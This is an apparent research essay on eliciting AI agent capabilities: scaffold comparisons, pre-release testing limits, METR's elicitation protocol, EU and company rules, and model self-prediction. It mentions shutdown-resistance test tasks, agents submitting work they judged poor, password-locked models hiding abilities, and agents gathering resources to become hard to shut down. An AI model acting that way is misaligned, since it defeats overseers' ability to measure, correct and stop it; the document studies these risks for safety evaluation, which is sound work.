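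All of these estimates date from 2023. Davidson and colleagues took the data from papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose tests that favored their own methods. Most of the models belong to the GPT-3 and PaLM generation. Later studies of scaffolds mostly report scores or time horizons instead.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents for dangerous abilities, published a controlled comparison of agents built on successive versions of GPT-4, starting with the base model, which OpenAI had not released to the public. Because the underlying model stayed the same, METR could compare what OpenAI's further training had added with what an outside group could add afterwards.

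The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, copy a simple web game, fine-tune an image classifier, keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down, or answer hard science questions with a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up 61 percent of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

METR built four scaffolds, roughly in the order in which its own methods had developed over a year:

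- The basic agent could run shell commands and Python, which it requested in plain text.
- The chat agent used OpenAI's message format and its built-in way of calling functions.
- The "all tools" agent could also edit files, browse, look at images and use tools for structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

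Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by that limit.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic, plus an example of an agent at work | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 version | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 version | All tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's training added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the difference would be 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so it was evidently easier to lose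 performance with a poor scaffold than to gain much with a good one.

Only the part of the 25-point gain between the March and June versions of GPT-4 came after release, and OpenAI made that improvement. The gain is measured from a base model that the public never had, and most outsiders first used GPT-4 in March 2023, when it already followed instructions. The base model's 5 percent is also partly due to weak prompting, because METR spent only a day or two getting it to act as an agent. METR's 8-point gain, by contrast, came entirely after release.

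METR lists reasons its figures could be too high or too low. For some task families, it had checked that an agent on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task, which favours tasks where agents of this strength differ. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, did not train the agent on human demonstrations, and used tasks that may resemble OpenAI's own training more than dangerous tasks would. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders will find it hard to improve the model dramatically.

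### Newer comparisons of scaffolds

That conclusion has held up in METR's later work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests a common objection, that METR's simple scaffolds must understate what models can do because companies have put great effort into coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measures the time horizon, here the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

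METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurement of the model in ReAct, a plain loop of action and result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurement of that model in Triframe, in which one model call gives advice, several others propose actions and others rate them. To see whether the differences could be chance, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, so if anything it was slightly worse.

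Claude Code and Codex are commercial products for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no such person. The scaffolds had some odd effects on these tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code drew up a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results.

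METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary result. METR's adaptation of the two products was rough, and a little extra prompting against giving up early might have helped. Codex might also work better with the GPT-5-Codex variant than with GPT-5, though METR doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would equal only about four months of progress in models, because horizons have doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

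Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points.) Epoch AI considers the scaffold the largest influence on the score and finds that it matters more for weaker models.

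These results conflict less than they seem to. An "up to" figure is the difference between the best and worst scaffolds tried, so one bad scaffold is enough to make it large. METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, on a measure with wide margins of error. An outsider can expect a large gain from replacing a bad scaffold with a decent one, but a much smaller gain from replacing a decent one with an elaborate one.

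The tie METR found does not hold on every test. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models in their developers' own scaffolds searched and explored the code 1.5 to 2 times as much as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher. SWE Atlas includes tasks that require investigating an unfamiliar code base, where more searching should help. Scale AI's generic scaffold may also have been weaker than METR's.

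Scaffolds can also get worse. According to Future AGI, a software vendor, the study *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same model in 35 successive releases of the coding program Qwen Code. Quality rose and fell across releases, and the study traced the changes to the program.

Some apparent gains come from repairing faults in the connection to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test with a simulated customer, when the evaluator used MiniMax's own interface instead of the standard one. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned nothing. An evaluator who counted those responses as the model's failures would underestimate the model, and would later see an apparent gain when the host fixed the fault.

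### A forecast of the elicitation gap

If scaffolds matter less as models improve, the gap between a simple agent and the best available one should shrink. This can be checked against results from early 2025 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models the same simple agent with a shell, Python and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with this agent. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent, but it used more computation and had instructions written for this kind of task.

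The researchers predicted both quantities from the date. A straight line takes the release date $x$ to the model's Elo rating $z$, which reflects how often people prefer its answers, and an S-shaped curve $\sigma$ takes the rating to the benchmark score $y$:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The constants $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ come from fitting past results. The forecast for January 2026 was 54 percent with the simple agent ("low elicitation") and 87 percent with the best public agents ("high elicitation"), a gap of 33 points.

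The high forecast was somewhat too optimistic at first. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* lists 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0 percent for GPT-5.2, and Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* reports 81.42 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to pass 90 percent around March 2026, and in April one of the benchmark's creators wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9 percent.

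The low forecast was much too low. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a second-hand account, reports 74 percent for GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's scaffold, a simple loop. A simple agent was forecast to reach 90 percent in January 2028, but by the second half of 2026, Vals AI had results for Claude Opus 5 that work out to about 97 percent, in a setup meant to rely on the model rather than the harness.

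So the gap nearly closed because the lower score rose. OpenAI's reported score and the score in Epoch AI's simple loop differed by 6 points for GPT-5.2 and by 8 points for GPT-5.1 (76.3 percent against 68). The two organizations also used different settings and slightly different sets of tasks, so gu-log goes too far in attributing the whole difference to the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the organization upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time.

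The likely reason is that developers began training models to do what scaffolds had done for them. An elaborate scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included instructions to isolate the bug, write a test and try again after a failure. Newer models do this unprompted. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because their method did not account for models trained to reason at length.

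The scores exaggerate how fully the gap between scaffolds has closed, for two reasons. First, scores near 100 percent leave little room for scaffolds to differ. Second, OpenAI found that models had been exposed to some of the answers, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its scaffold.

### The dispute over how much remains

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued publicly about whether released models have a large "overhang" of unused ability. Those who think so point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, hardly anyone knew most of what people later got it to do. They add that companies now race to train the next model and spend far less effort on understanding the present one, and that almost nobody returns to models two generations old. In their view, critics' inability to name a task that current models could do with better elicitation proves little, because critics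 could not have named chain-of-thought prompting in 2020 either. They expect people to discover more techniques over the next three years.

Sceptics argue that large-scale reinforcement learning already elicits a model's capabilities. It rewards whatever gets the task done over millions of attempts, so a person writing prompts is unlikely to find much that training missed. Sceptics also say that the failures they see in daily use look like failures of understanding. When a model misreads the logic of an unfamiliar program, for example, a scaffold does not supply the missing understanding. They accept that very heavy spending on each task could help. One rough guess in the debate was that such spending might bring results forward by 6 to 12 months, at a cost few would pay.

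The two sides define unused ability somewhat differently. Sceptics exclude gains that require enormous spending on each answer, and they discount gains from prompts that a person has tailored to one task, because the person supplied some of the intelligence. Someone who worries about what a determined group could do with a stolen model would count both.

Researchers also disagree about how much hidden ability models have on tasks that training does not cover. Reinforcement learning needs a checkable result, and developers have spent much more on training models to code than on training them to run a business, for example. After Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's Project Vend, Anthropic thought many of Claude's mistakes very likely came from missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier business tools. Sceptics reply that one can put a rough upper limit on this hidden ability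 by assuming a model could do messy tasks as well as it does the tasks it trained on. This works only if ability on the two kinds of task is comparable, and nobody has a good way of checking that.

One participant proposed testing whether the best model of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if people elicited it as well as they can. SWE-bench Verified gives a partial answer. The best public scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.2 percent, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 63.7 percent without a custom scaffold, according to Keenable. Many skilled developers competing on a well-known benchmark had therefore gained about as much as one new model brought, but their best score was still far below Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9 percent. This fits the sceptics' view. A result on Polyglot does not, because Liu and colleagues' evolved scaffold lifted a small Qwen model above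 GPT-5's published score.

### Does the bottleneck explain the disagreement?

Both sides could be right about different tasks. A model may fail because it lacks one thing, such as access to a database, a record of its earlier moves or room to write down intermediate results, and supplying it could raise the model's score sharply. But a scaffold mostly creates more opportunities for error if the model fails because it misjudges the problem at many separate points.

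If this idea is right, the same enhancement should help greatly on tasks that need what it supplies and hardly at all on other tasks. Toolformer's results fit this prediction. A calculator improved the model's arithmetic, but a translation tool did not improve its translations, presumably because lack of access to a translator was not what limited them.

It also predicts small gains once an agent has what a task requires. METR's basic agent of 2024 already had a shell and Python, and adding more tools and a reward model raised its score by 8 points, though that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with an open model from OpenAI on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no tools. The scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test of 198 questions.

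Even a model trained well as an agent should do worse when it lacks a resource it needs. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 17.5 to 98 percent with a harness that preserved its memory. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that good training leaves little to gain, because OpenAI had trained Astra extensively and the test still hindered it in a way that had little to do with solving the games.

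But the bottleneck also depends on the model. On the same 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold fell from 29 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 6 or 8 with the GPT-5 models. The elicitation gap measured for one model is therefore a poor guide to the gap for its successor.

The measured gain also depends on how much effort people have put into improving agents. For the hacking benchmark Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of only 11 points between simple agents and the best ones, a third of the gap for SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to do well on Cybench. A small measured gap can mean either that a model has little latent capability left to reveal or that people haven't tried hard to reveal it.

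The bottleneck explanation also risks being circular. If an enhancement works, we can conclude that it removed a bottleneck, and if it fails, that the bottleneck was elsewhere. Scale AI's result and METR's can both be explained this way, although they point in opposite directions. In a fair test, researchers would read the failed attempts first, write down what they think was missing, and then change only that. It would support the explanation if models with a "missing resource" diagnosis improved much more than the rest.

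Researchers can only diagnose bottlenecks they have thought of. In 2021, someone reading GPT-3's wrong answers to word problems would probably have concluded that it could not do the reasoning, not that it needed to be asked to write out its steps.

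## What a test before release can establish

If a model completes a task during testing, its weights are sufficient for that task in at least one setup. If it fails, the evaluators know only that it didn't succeed with their setup in the attempts they made. An apparent success may come from a memorized answer or a scoring bug, but the evaluators can check for these by reading the run. After a failure, they have no runs from a better scaffold to read, so they can't check whether the model would have succeeded with one.

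### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and fails every time. As with repeated sampling, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

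If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 2.95 percent. The test is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 3 percent, and at that rate 1,000 attempts in deployment would yield about 30 successes.

Three percent is the highest success rate consistent with the test result, and the true rate may well be zero. But much lower rates can still matter. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the model has a 90 percent chance of failing all 100 test attempts, while 1,000 attempts by users have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. To be 95 percent confident that deployment will produce less than one success on average, evaluators would need about three times as many failed test attempts as there will be attempts in deployment, which is not feasible for a model with millions of users.

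How much a low success rate matters depends on the harm. METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, averages the results of repeated runs instead of checking whether the model ever succeeds. Most of the tasks are routine steps that an agent would have to get right repeatedly to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent with a 10 percent chance of completing each step would complete five in a row once in 100,000 tries on average. With a task such as building a bioweapon, a single success would be enough to cause the harm. For such tasks, METR would consider giving the agent about ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, retries and one long attempt.

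All these figures describe the model in the evaluators' setup. More attempts make the rate for that setup more precise, but they don't show how the model would perform in a better one. No number of reruns in the Standard harness would have shown ARC Prize that GPT-6 Astra scores much higher with the Provider Adapter.

### METR's procedure for elicitation

METR (2024) also published guidelines meant to make failures more informative. The aim is a score that reflects what moderate further work could achieve, without requiring evaluators to do all that work. METR had not yet tried the full procedure and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

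The evaluators start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. They give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

The evaluators then improve the agent on a development set, a group of tasks separate from the test set that determines the final score. Tuning the scaffold on the test tasks could produce an agent that is good at those tasks and little else. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the agent has become too specialized in the development tasks.

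After each round, the evaluators read the failed runs and sort the failures by whether more work could plausibly fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a little training data, a small change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly any task. Examples include refusing a task and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" is a failure with an easy fix that may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could be told to hurry, but it might then make careless mistakes on other tasks.

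The evaluators continue this work until they have dealt with every spurious failure and the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important causes.

On the test set, spurious failures don't count against the model. The evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the agent and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures count if the evaluators made a good-faith effort to fix failures of the same type on the development set. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs as either real or spurious failures, but they have to choose before the test.

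Even a "real" failure doesn't prove that the weights lack the ability. One of METR's examples of a real failure is a long task on which the agent can't compress everything it has learned into its context. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed how the harness managed its memory. METR's definition allows for such cases by including failures caused by missing tools that would take a lot of labour to build or identify. The classification therefore depends partly on which fixes evaluators know about at the time.

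The evaluators also have to show how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities, because a developer that wants a low score can get one without cheating if it elicits them poorly. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month, at a cost of less than $2 million. Each task gets a computation budget of at least twice what the human labour for that task would cost. If a developer's own team can't improve a model's performance much in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make a difficult improvement easy.

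Finally, the evaluators explain every imperfect run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. They don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untried strategies would work. METR suggests checking these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. Evaluators can also test the procedure in advance by checking whether it recovers the hidden abilities of a password-locked model.

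### Adding a margin

The resulting score describes the model at the time of the test, so METR's protocol adds a margin for later enhancements. It sorts tasks into levels, where a task at level $L$ takes a skilled person between $4^L$ and $4^{L+1}$ minutes. The evaluators average the success rates at each level and add up the averages to get the model's own level $L$, which they convert into a time horizon in hours:

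$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

Suppose a model's success rates add up to 3.75, which gives a horizon of about 3 hours, and the developer requires stronger security at 8 hours. If the evaluators expect later elicitation to double the horizon, the adjusted figure is 6 hours and the model stays below the threshold. If they expect it to quadruple the horizon, the figure is 12 hours and the model needs the stronger security. The evaluators can't tell from the test result which multiplier to use.

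METR ran an experiment with GPT-4 in 2024 to help with this choice, but the gain from its own scaffolds was not statistically significant. In the UK AI Security Institute's later tests on hacking tasks, a larger token budget alone lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. A developer that tested with the smaller budget and allowed for a doubling would have greatly underestimated the horizon.

Random variation in scores adds to this uncertainty. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the score includes the threshold, METR tells evaluators to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. They also have to correct for early stopping, since a team that keeps testing until the result looks safe will sometimes get that result by chance.

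### What the EU and companies require

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose other ways to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission could begin enforcement in August 2026. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

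Under the Code, evaluations must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Companies must match both the scaffolds and tools they expect the model to be used with and the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse it. To do this, they can adjust the computation budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tune the model. The standard gets stricter as elicitation methods improve.

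The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these terms with what eight developers report about their tests. The reported methods include using flexible token limits in hacking evaluations and measuring results over five attempts in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and "capability improvements after the time of assessment", but it gives no number or formula.

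Its re-evaluation rules are more specific. A company must update its report on a model if the grounds for considering the risks acceptable have weakened materially. One example is a material change in capabilities or affordances through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

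A company can skip the six-month update if its model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. This leaves room for dispute when outsiders discover a much better scaffold for a model the company has left alone. On a narrow reading, nothing has changed, because the weights and the official tools are the same. But the Code defines elicitation as work to measure what a model can "likely" attain, and it counts major improvements in evaluation methods as grounds for an update. The Code also instructs companies to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which favours counting the new scaffold as a change.

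Companies also have their own policies, which they can revise themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. The previous generation of the policy, which includes the 2025 version (Anthropic, 2025), treated six months of accumulated progress in elicitation as a reason to assess a model again. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced a new structure based on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has the same structure. It may no longer include the six-month trigger, and any replacement would belong in its section on the scope and timing of Risk Reports.

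In Version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened outside review by authorizing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. With enough access and time, these reviewers could examine how well Anthropic elicited its models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices align with the EU's Code and a California law. To the extent that those practices align, OpenAI has a reason to reassess an existing model when its tools become materially more powerful, whatever the Preparedness Framework requires.

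### Audits when affordances change

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues proposed a broader trigger for audits, which would cover any decision that expands a system's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world). Such decisions include adding tools or scaffolds, weakening guardrails and distributing the system more widely. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and would be more thorough for more capable systems and larger changes.

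They consider affordances a better basis for audits than the usual distinction between training and deployment. A model that learns by talking to people can already affect the world during training, and a deployed model may gain new powers long after release. To illustrate their proposal, suppose a company upgrades a deployed chatbot that could previously only answer questions.

If the company adds a browser, the chatbot can look up facts it lacks and follow instructions it finds online. The auditors would rerun the earlier tests for dangerous capabilities with the browser connected. They would also check whether the system could use the browser to obtain further affordances, for example by opening accounts or renting computers. Without this second check, they would test only its contextual capabilities and miss its reachable ones.

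Persistent memory is harder to audit because its contents change. Sharkey and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with databases that a model retrieves information from. If the developer fills the database beforehand, auditors can check it once, but if it grows during use, they need to keep checking. By the same reasoning, a test with an empty memory reveals little about an agent that has kept notes for six months. Auditors could test the agent after long practice runs and then repeat the tests on memories from actual use, while protecting users' privacy.

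The ability to run other agents can turn a rare success into a likely one. If one attempt succeeds 3 percent of the time, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of fifty independent copies will succeed. Auditors would therefore have to test the whole group with a realistic budget. The company could also limit this ability. Sharkey and colleagues suggest guardrails that require an agent to get a person's permission before it creates new copies of itself, spends money, runs code or goes online.

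Under the EU's Code, these upgrades would require a full assessment in advance only if the change were material, which the company itself initially decides. If a customer makes the upgrade instead, for example by connecting the model to a browser through the company's API, the company may have to update its report, but only within a reasonable time after it finds out.

### Objections and replies

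Safety margins are guesses, as METR accepts. It said in 2024 that it could not yet defend a general rule for converting scores into precautions. But leaving out the margin is also a guess, because it assumes that later enhancements will add nothing. The gains from better memory and larger budgets contradict that assumption. Developers can improve their guesses by publishing them in advance and comparing them with later results. The Code supports this by listing the accuracy of similar past assessments among the things a margin should reflect. Such comparisons may also show that a margin was too large. For example, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap between simple and elaborate agents on SWE-bench Verified that was several times the gap later seen with the GPT-5 models.

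Outsiders can also change scaffolds without telling anyone, so a rule that applies only to the developer's own changes will miss many improvements. The Code addresses this through monitoring after release. It suggests methods such as watching public forums and software repositories, and it requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to versions with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models that are no riskier than one already judged safe. Monitoring can reveal a popular new scaffold, but probably not one that a small group keeps secret.

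Discovering a capability late matters most when the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them. The safety margin then has to cover everything that fine-tuning and better scaffolds might add later. Sharkey and colleagues would require developers to show that publishing weights is safe before they do it.

Strong elicitation is also expensive. METR estimates that ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and finding spurious failures takes a lot of skilled labour. Evaluators often get too little time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, about ten days of access were apparently not enough to fix the spurious failures, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

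A company can reduce the work of testing by not running a full assessment for every small change. The Code provides for lighter, often automated tests at set points, such as when inference computation or affordances increase, and for a full assessment if the results are worrying. METR likewise lets evaluators cut short the hardest tasks when the model obviously has little chance. This makes frequent testing practical, but the lighter tests also need up-to-date elicitation, because a test with a poor scaffold will miss the improvements that made retesting necessary.

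Worst-case assumptions can also overstate the risk. Evaluators who wrongly classify failures as spurious will credit the model with abilities it lacks. They may assume an attacker with unlimited money, or ignore safeguards that would stop most people. To isolate the effect of safeguards, the Code requires companies to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place.

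METR replies that an early warning should usually lead to a pause and a better evaluation, rather than to expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, but a developer under commercial pressure could design the new evaluation to produce the result it wants. METR therefore wants independent experts to examine the replacement tests and their results, with public scrutiny where possible.

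## What language models know about their own options

Evaluators can miss what a language model could do with a better scaffold, and the model's own knowledge of its options may be no more complete. A model's output depends only on its weights and context, so its predictions about its own abilities must come from these too. This matters for any safety rule that relies on the model's estimates of what it can do.

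### Where the picture comes from

A model can learn from its training data what shells, browsers and calculators do, and what earlier models managed to do with them. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) notes that this knowledge is frozen. It therefore can't include tools that are built later, or what people later discover about the model. For example, GPT-3's training data ended before anyone had measured the effect of "Let's think step by step", so GPT-3 could not have learned from that data that the sentence would sharply raise its scores.

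The prompt can supply newer information, such as descriptions of the available tools. But these descriptions may be incomplete or wrong, and they rarely cover how well this particular model uses the tools.

A model can also learn about its options by trying things. In an agent loop, a list of files may show a program that the prompt didn't mention, and an error message may show that the model lacks a permission. The model can use that information only while the scaffold keeps it in the context or the notes.

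A model's knowledge of its own work can depend heavily on what is in its context. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. With the session record intact, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, other time cues and the agents' hidden reasoning, the factor rose to 5.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had been working out the time from the record, and without those clues they mostly guessed, especially on short science questions.

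### Why an option can work before the model represents it

A tool call works if the model outputs the right tokens and the scaffold is set up to run them. The model does not need to have predicted that the call would work.

Suppose an agent has to read a file in an obsolete format. Its first plan is to write a converter. At step five it lists the installed programs, finds one that opens the format, reads the manual and runs it. The agent could have used the program from the beginning, but its earlier plans didn't include it, and any estimate it gave at step one of its chance of success would not have accounted for it.

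Representation is also a matter of degree. At step one, the agent might have expected that a shell would probably contain something useful. It would then have placed some value on the program without identifying it.

A model can benefit from some improvements without planning for them. For example, the Provider Adapter harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, and the model did not need to predict by how much.

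### Predicting success before an attempt

Models also misjudge options they do represent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They measured overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Discrimination, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solves got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it fails, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can become more overconfident without any change in discrimination, for example by adding 20 points to every estimate.

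The researchers asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had it write the solutions. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers had to turn reasoning off because a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. The results therefore describe reasoning models in an unusually weak setup.

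In a second experiment, models could accept or decline contracts to write code. Correct code earned a dollar and incorrect code cost a dollar. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts, with the earlier contracts and outcomes in each sequence kept in its context. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

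By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and earned roughly nothing. The Claude model had become more selective without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model can solve 70 percent of the tasks in the half it rates most highly and 30 percent of the rest. It earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, but with the same estimates it earns $0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.20$ dollars per contract offered if it accepts only the higher-rated half. Every model stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time on average even with its failures in the context.

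Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions followed the stated probabilities. At each level of profit so far, $w$, they looked for a threshold $p_T(w)$ above which the model accepts. A rational agent at its threshold doesn't care whether it accepts or declines, so its utility function $u$ must satisfy

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T(w))\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

For example, if a model with no profit yet accepts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70 percent, setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1) \approx -2.3$. Losing a dollar then counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Thresholds like this explained nearly all the decisions, and every model was risk-averse. The models made bad decisions mainly because they overestimated their chances of success.

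### Does experience during a task correct the estimate?

Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. They expected the estimates to improve as the work progressed, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination, or ability to tell the two apart, improved at first. It then fell below its starting level as confidence on the failing tasks caught up. Discrimination improved over the course of the task for most of the OpenAI models. Reasoning models were no better than the others.

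*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model made the estimates. It could read the project's files but not run code. Depending on the test, it saw only the task, part of the record of the attempt, or the finished fix. The table gives average predictions in percent.

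| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Average confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the decline mostly does not reflect learning from experience. For Claude, it fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38. Stopping runs when confidence fell would therefore have ended good runs along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

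Seeing the finished fix didn't help either. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure the difference is real. On one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the model put its chance of success at 45 percent beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a setting. It raised that estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible-looking fix, but the fix failed.

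Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT, estimates fell equally for good and bad fixes, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked as well. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad fixes, which suggests these models found real bugs, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

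Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The reason is unclear, because the studies differed in their models, their tasks and the role of the model making the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read the record. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports overconfidence in the middle of long tasks. Halfway through, confidence averaged 77 percent, but 31 percent of attempts succeeded. The estimates at the last step were better, though still much too high.

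Training can do more than asking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, state its confidence $c$ at every step of a simulated task. Part of its reward was

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

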